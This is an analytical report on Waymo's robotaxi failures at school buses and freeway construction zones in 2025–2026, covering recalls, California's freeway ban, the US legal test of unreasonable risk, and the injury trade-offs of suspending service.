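The autumn of 2026 offers better evidence for Waymo. In November, at least ten weeks into the new school year, the company told reporters that it had received no citations since March. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have recorded about 15 passes in those ten weeks. By the rule of three, seeing none when 15 were expected means that the rate is probably no more than a fifth of what it was. This assumes that the district's cameras and reviewers worked as they had the year before, and that most recorded passes lead to a citation. If only half do, the limit is two fifths. The fleet has also grown, which strengthens the evidence. Waymo's cars therefore very likely pass fewer stopped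 buses in Austin than in autumn 2025, though these figures can't show which software update caused the improvement.

### When most incidents come after the remedy

This improvement can be consistent with NHTSA's finding that most reported incidents happened after Waymo completed the school bus remedy on 17 November 2025. The period after the remedy was much longer, so it could include more incidents even if they happened less often. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* also reports NHTSA's finding.

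Assume that the earlier period had ten school weeks and the later one 35, and that the fleet drove 1.5 times as much per week in the later one. The later period then has 35 × 1.5 ÷ 10 = 5.25 times as many opportunities. The share of incidents that falls after the remedy depends on how much the rate changed:

| Change in the violation rate | Share of incidents after the remedy |
|---|---|
| No change | 84% |
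| Halved | 72% |
| Down 81% | 50% |
| Down 90% | 34% |

On these assumptions, "a majority" is compatible with anything from no improvement to a fall of up to 81%. Detection probably improved too, because hardly anyone was looking for Waymo cars at school buses before October 2025, but afterwards NHTSA was asking for reports and Austin was searching its footage. That would put more of the known incidents in the later period even if the cars drove better.

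NHTSA could settle much of this by publishing monthly counts of incidents and encounters. In its letter to Tesla, the agency asked for similar data on the expected and actual reduction in incidents from each software change.

### Construction zones, April to June 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, and by the following spring it also offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Miami. Its cars had serious trouble with freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove past them into a planned construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April.

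Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee, which reviews road incidents, began meeting about these events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better advance information about closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the next failure, which was different. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

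The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that had the fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver. According to Waymo, the cars had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, had not recognised the zone, or both.

A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception or a better map. If it recognises the closure but enters anyway to get away from something else, the fault is in its software's priorities. In the school bus case, the software similarly put keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped. Two recalls are too few to establish a general weakness, but it would be sensible to test other situations in which avoiding one problem means breaking a firm rule.

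The dates also point to a shared cause. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days, and independent mistakes would almost certainly have been more spread out. More likely, a few closures had a layout the software couldn't handle and one car after another made the same mistake, whereas a human driver who strays into a closed lane usually does so alone.

Waymo started installing the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It added these dates to an amended version of the report, which NHTSA received on 2 July. According to news reports, freeway service returned in late July, so the 25 June date may refer to a first stage of driving.

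To fix the problem, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down and remote help don't prevent a violation, but they make it less dangerous. An evaluator should therefore track both how often the cars enter closures and how fast they drive inside them.

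### The November incursions and California's freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

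California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from the state's freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets, although it still tests there with trained specialists at the wheel.

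Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. The evidence on the spring events favours the DMV, since Waymo itself had recalled the cars over a software fault. The November entries are harder to classify because Waymo has not published a detailed cause. The June update may have failed to correct the original fault, or it may have worked and a different fault led the cars into the same kind of danger.

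A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the June remedy reduced the rate of entries. Entries come in bunches, so days with entries are a better measure than the number of entries. There were three such days in the roughly 27 weeks from the launch of freeway trips in Los Angeles to the May pause, or one every nine weeks. At that rate, we would expect about two in the 14 to 19 weeks between the return to freeways and 5 November. The public record has one, but even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be one or none about 40% to 50% of the time.

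There may also have been entries that the public did not hear about. Waymo announced two further recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) links the recall over closed lanes to 11 entries. It is unclear whether any of these happened in the spring, but if all 11 came after the June update, eight were in addition to the three near Burlingame.

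The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one report gave 3,871, but that is the size of the June recall. The same report said that Waymo had already installed an update for the police signals and was still developing one for the closed lanes.

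The restriction will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed for, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Restricts Waymo Robotaxis from Freeway Driving* (2026). The DMV has not published a target rate or a required number of tests.

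By the rule of three, if Waymo's test cars approached 100 freeway closures a week (an assumed figure), they would need about three weeks without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 30 weeks to show one below 0.1%. The closures would have to be different ones, because a hundred cars passing the same row of cones provide little more information than one. Waymo would also have to count each time a specialist took over before a closure as a possible failure, and use replay to find out what the software would have done. The obvious first check would be to run the April, May and November scenes through the new software, since a failure on those would rule out the fix before any road test.

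At the end of November 2026, Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off freeways across the country. The DMV had given no date for a decision.

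## Weighing a repeated violation against a good crash record

California took Waymo's cars off its freeways until the company can show it has fixed the construction-zone problem. Austin's school district had asked only for a pause during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said Waymo's staff "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to Futurism's *Straight Bussin*. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Education Week.

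Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, found the refusal concerning because, by Cummings's estimate, the buses need only about 45 minutes at each end of the day. Philip Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, accuses Waymo of gambling with children's lives and says "it is not their gamble to make". Waymo has responded in each case by citing its crash record.

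### What the overall record can justify

The best argument for Waymo is that its cars hurt fewer people. In Austin they had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.25. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled when to deploy automated cars and found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. In Koopman's newsletter, a reader raised a similar objection, asking whether a car that is worse in a few rare situations might still be worth having if it saves lives overall.

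These are good reasons to have the cars on the road, but weaker reasons to tolerate a known fault, because a company can usually change how its cars behave around school buses without losing the benefits of the rest of their driving.

Waymo also uses its crash rate as evidence of competence. If its cars could not handle "many of the challenging situations" that people face, the company argues, their crash rates would not be so much lower. This can be tested with a simple product:

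added crashes per million miles = encounters per million miles × failure rate × injury crashes per failure

Suppose Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses per million miles, illegally passed every one, and caused an injury crash once every 10,000 passes. All three figures are assumptions. The passes would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's Austin rate from 0.52 to 0.62. That would still be 81% below the human benchmark, compared with 84% now. A fleet that never stopped for school buses could therefore have an excellent crash record.

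Red lights are different because they are so common. If the cars met 500,000 red lights per million miles and ran them all, with the same crash risk each time, they would have about 50 injury crashes per million miles, or 15 times the human benchmark. Waymo's argument therefore works for situations that are frequent or often lead to crashes, such as its own examples of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights, but it doesn't work for school buses.

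Human drivers also break the school bus rule, and far more often in total. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’* reports that NASDPTS's estimate of their illegal passes has fallen by 15% in two years. Koopman replies that people face fines and points for it, and can eventually lose their licences. He would require a robotaxi to be at least as safe as "a careful and competent human driver" in each situation, which is a stricter standard than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers. Koopman's standard suits a clear rule like this one, which an attentive driver can nearly always follow, but it would be harder to apply to an awkward merge, where nobody knows how often a competent driver makes a mistake.

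In *A National Action Plan for School Bus Safety*, Snider (2026) goes further and asks automated vehicle companies to ensure that their cars stop for "every school bus, every child, every time". This is a sensible goal for engineers, but regulators still need a numerical threshold because no finite record can prove a violation rate of zero.

Koopman also thinks Waymo is much worse than human drivers at this, perhaps ten times worse. The estimate compares 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with a rate of roughly 1% among the city's human drivers. But each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, more than four times as much as a person who drives 12,000 miles a year. Adjusting for mileage reduces the ratio from 12 to about three, which is still a poor result for a company that says its cars do better than people.

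### The case for acting on one rule

Nobody was hurt in the 24 Austin passes, but that record is compatible with an injury risk as high as 12% per pass. Snider adds that near misses often go unrecorded unless a camera catches them.

Data on human drivers suggest that the risk is much lower than 12%. The Kansas State Department of Education's *2024-2025 National School Bus Loading and Unloading Survey* (2025) lists nine children killed by vehicles passing a school bus over five school years. At about 40 million illegal passes a year, that is one death per 22 million passes, half the rate that NHTSA's figures implied. The Kansas figure may be too low, because the period includes the pandemic and some states did not take part. Even so, a severe harm may be missing from Waymo's data because it is very unlikely. The argument from hidden risk is stronger for a new kind of failure with no human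 record for comparison.

The risk also falls on people who did not choose it. Children aged nine or younger account for 73% of the 1,279 students killed while getting on or off school buses in the past 55 years, though the bus struck more of them than other vehicles did. However, the people human drivers would have hit did not choose that risk either, and some of them are children. Waymo's cars have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark, so a child who walks around Austin could well be safer overall with those cars on the road. The objection about consent is strongest when the company could remove the risk cheaply and chooses not to.

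When every car in a fleet shares a fault, a larger fleet commits more violations. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its present number. If Austin's fleet grew fivefold with the fault uncorrected, 1.5 illegal passes a week would become 7.5. The number of crashes avoided would also grow fivefold, so expansion doesn't change the balance between them. But each week of delay in fixing the fault would result in more illegal passes, which gives the company a reason to finish the repair before it adds cars.

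Koopman also argues from the shared software that Waymo drove most of its miles on earlier versions, so those miles don't show that the current one is safe, and that a fault that remains after two attempted fixes casts doubt on the company's testing. The doubt about testing seems justified. The crash record has remained good, however, with an injury crash rate for April to June 2026 still about 83% below the human benchmark.

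Koopman also imagines a driver who contests a ticket for passing a stopped school bus by saying they have done it dozens of times without hitting a child. No traffic court would accept that defence, and US vehicle safety law treats defects similarly.

### The legal test of unreasonable risk

NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA (2016) explained the test in an enforcement bulletin that covers self-driving software. It has two parts:

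1. **Is there a defect?** A vehicle has one if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number has to be more than trivial, but it need not be a large share of the total. The agency considers the failure rate, the rates of comparable parts, the part's importance to safety, and how severe the harm would be. If engineers know the cause, a defect can exist before anything has failed.
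2. **Is the risk unreasonable?** This part looks ahead. In general, the defect must be likely to lead to a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number can suffice. Nobody has to have been injured yet, and it is no defence that failures are becoming rarer.

Neither part includes a good record elsewhere. The bulletin allows comparisons with peer vehicles, but only of how often they have the failure in question. It is unclear whether a court would accept human drivers as peers of an automated driver. Waymo's Safety Board evidently thought the comparison relevant, since it looked at how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall.

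A court can rule against a manufacturer even when little harm is expected, as the D.C. Circuit did in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). A steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs could break and leave the driver without control. GM's expert predicted that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries, and put the chance of a death below 1%. The court relied on three undisputed facts: GM had sold six times as many replacement parts as for neighbouring model years, the part had failed while people were driving, and its failure meant a loss of control.

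NHTSA's bulletin also quotes a sentence from this case that seems to fit automated cars well: a defect that is "systematic and is prevalent in a particular class" of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk. The sentence comes from Judge Leventhal, who dissented in part, not from the majority's short opinion. Leventhal also thought a manufacturer could rebut the presumption by showing that the failures happen where they are not dangerous.

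Waymo could attempt such a rebuttal, since according to its recall report the sensors for detecting people kept working during the passes, but it would need good data. Leventhal gave little weight to the lack of complaints about the Cadillacs, because GM could have found out what happened when the part broke but didn't. By the same reasoning, "no citations since March" is a weaker defence than a count of encounters, which Waymo can produce.

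The fault that Waymo recalled probably met the test for unreasonable risk. Engineers knew the cause, every affected car had the software, and a child could be in the road. NHTSA's concern was also about future harm. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes the agency as saying that such driving "may increase the risk of crash, injury, and property damage". But an unreasonable risk only obliges the company to repair the cars. It doesn't settle whether they should carry passengers in the meantime.

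### The cost of suspending service in bus hours

Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating for eight hours and ten minutes each school day. Waymo's figures for the city imply that its cars have about 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would (3.25 − 0.52). We need four assumptions to estimate how many more injury crashes a suspension would lead to.

Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. If a tenth of those miles were in Austin and spread evenly across all hours, about 49,000 miles a week fell within the district's hours. The true figure may be higher, because people travel less at night.

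Without Waymo, some riders would take a human-driven taxi or their own car, and others would walk, catch a bus or stay at home. The table uses two values for the share of Waymo's miles that human drivers would cover instead.

Waymo's benchmark may be too high for replacement drivers because it covers average drivers at all hours, including the more dangerous ones late at night. The table also includes the IIHS study's much lower human rate for Austin, 1.44 injury crashes per million miles.

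**Illegal passes.** The suspension would prevent all 1.5 passes a week.

The calculation is then:

extra injury crashes = miles × (share replaced × human rate − Waymo's rate)

| Share of miles replaced | Human rate per million miles | Extra injury crashes per school year | Injury risk per pass at which the suspension breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.25 | 4.8 | 1 in 11 |
| Half | 3.25 | 1.9 | 1 in 28 |
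| All | 1.44 | 1.6 | 1 in 34 |
| Half | 1.44 | 0.35 | 1 in 150 |

The suspension would reduce injury crashes, even without counting the risk from illegally passing school buses, if human drivers replaced less than 16% of the miles and crashed at Waymo's benchmark rate, or less than 36% at the IIHS rate. If they replaced more, the suspension would reduce injuries only if the illegal passes were dangerous enough to outweigh the added crashes.

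The illegal passes are probably not dangerous enough to justify the suspension. Snider reports more than 13,000 injuries a year in crashes related to school buses. Even if illegal passes caused all of them, which they certainly don't, that would be about one injury per 3,000 passes. An injured child may be hurt worse than the average person in the extra crashes a suspension would lead to, but counting only serious injuries still favors not suspending. At Waymo's Austin figures, about one pass in 180 would have to injure someone seriously for a suspension to prevent as many serious injuries as it caused. Passes by Waymo's cars would have to be many times more dangerous than those by human drivers to reach that rate.

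On injuries alone, Waymo had a reasonable case for refusing an eight-hour suspension. A shorter suspension of 45 minutes at each end of the school day would have meant fewer extra injury crashes, about 0.9 per school year under the assumptions in the table's top row. But the hours Austin ISD requested suggest its buses run for much longer than that.

The same arithmetic would also justify very frequent violations. If one in 3,000 illegal passes causes an injury, Waymo's cars could illegally pass 400 buses a week before suspending the service would break even in the top row. If they met only 200 stopped buses a week, they could pass every one of them and the calculation would still favour keeping the service. It compares only running the cars with not running them and leaves out every option in between, so it can't be used to decide how often they may break the rule.

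### Choosing a response

| Response | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide halt | About six extra injury crashes a week at two million miles, if human drivers replace every mile | A fault that could cause severe crashes almost anywhere |
| Pause in bus hours | Up to about five extra injury crashes per school year in Austin | A frequent failure that the company can't avoid in another way |
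| Limit by road type | Longer trips, and more driving on other roads | A fault that occurs on one kind of road |
| Avoiding stopped buses | Detours and longer waits | A fault that involves one recognisable object |
| Safety drivers in bus hours | About 8,000 working hours a week for 200 cars | A short period while the company tests a fix |
| Maximum rate per violation class | Counting and auditing encounters | Permanent regulation |
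| Continued service during repair | Violations continue at the old rate | A tested fix that is days away |

California responded to the construction-zone failures by barring Waymo's cars from freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban keeps the cars out of freeway closures. School buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so barring the cars from those streets would take away most of the service.

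Avoiding the buses looks like the best option for Austin. Koopman notes that school districts publish their stops and estimated times, and that Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could route its cars around active stops. It could also treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its signals appear to show. That rule would probably have prevented the pass on East Oltorf Street, despite the remote assistance agent's wrong answer. The cars would sometimes wait beside an empty parked bus, so they would need a safe way to turn around or take another street. The rule also works only if the software recognises the bus, so the routing matters too.

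Continuing service during the repair was defensible in early November 2025. Waymo finished installing its fix 18 days after approving it, and its cars could be expected to pass about four buses illegally in Austin during that time. Continuing was harder to defend in December, when the cars were still passing buses illegally after the update and nobody could say when a better fix would arrive. By then, Waymo should at least have kept its cars away from active bus stops.

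For the longer term, Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which enough points would lead to a halt or a restriction. But a fixed point limit would penalize fleets for driving more, because a fleet that drives as much as 850 people would collect points 850 times as fast as one person who drives equally well. A maximum rate of violations per opportunity avoids this problem.

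Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.1%, near the lower end of the rough estimates for human drivers in Austin. Ten violations in 3,000 encounters would be 0.33%, with a 95% interval from 0.16% to 0.61%. The regulator would then impose a restriction, because the whole interval is above the limit. Three violations would give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%, which includes the limit and is a reason to keep watching. The regulator could lift a restriction after about 3,000 encounters without a violation. It should publish the limit and the consequences in advance, because after an incident the company and the school district will each prefer a threshold that favors their side.

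### A reporting table for one violation class

A maximum rate is useful only if the company reports the same items every time. The table below uses Austin's public data to list those items for one class of violation, failing to stop or stay stopped for a school bus with active signals. Empty cells mark figures that do not appear to be public. Waymo could supply the number of encounters and the software versions, and the district could estimate how many violations its cameras miss. A column for the rest of 2026 would include the pass on 25 March, but the number of encounters would again be missing.

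| Item | Waymo, 19 August to 17 November 2025 | Waymo, 18 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Other drivers, August 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 19 | About 5 | About 7,000 |
| How the district found them | Bus cameras and police review | Bus cameras and police review | Bus cameras and police review |
| Share of all violations found | | | |
| Undetermined cases | | | |
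| Justified breaches | | | |
| Opportunities (stopped buses met with signals on) | | | |
| Rate per opportunity, with 95% interval | | | |
| Collisions | None reported | None reported | |
| Passes with a child in the road or about to cross | At least 1 | At least 1 | |
| Software version in each case | | | Not applicable |
| Causes identified so far | Software wrongly judged that the car was in the way | Wrong answer from remote assistance in one case; NTSB still investigating | Not applicable |
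| Violations without a known cause | | | Not applicable |
| Remedy | Update installed from 5 to 17 November | Further changes not described in detail | Fines |
| Maximum rate set in advance | | | |
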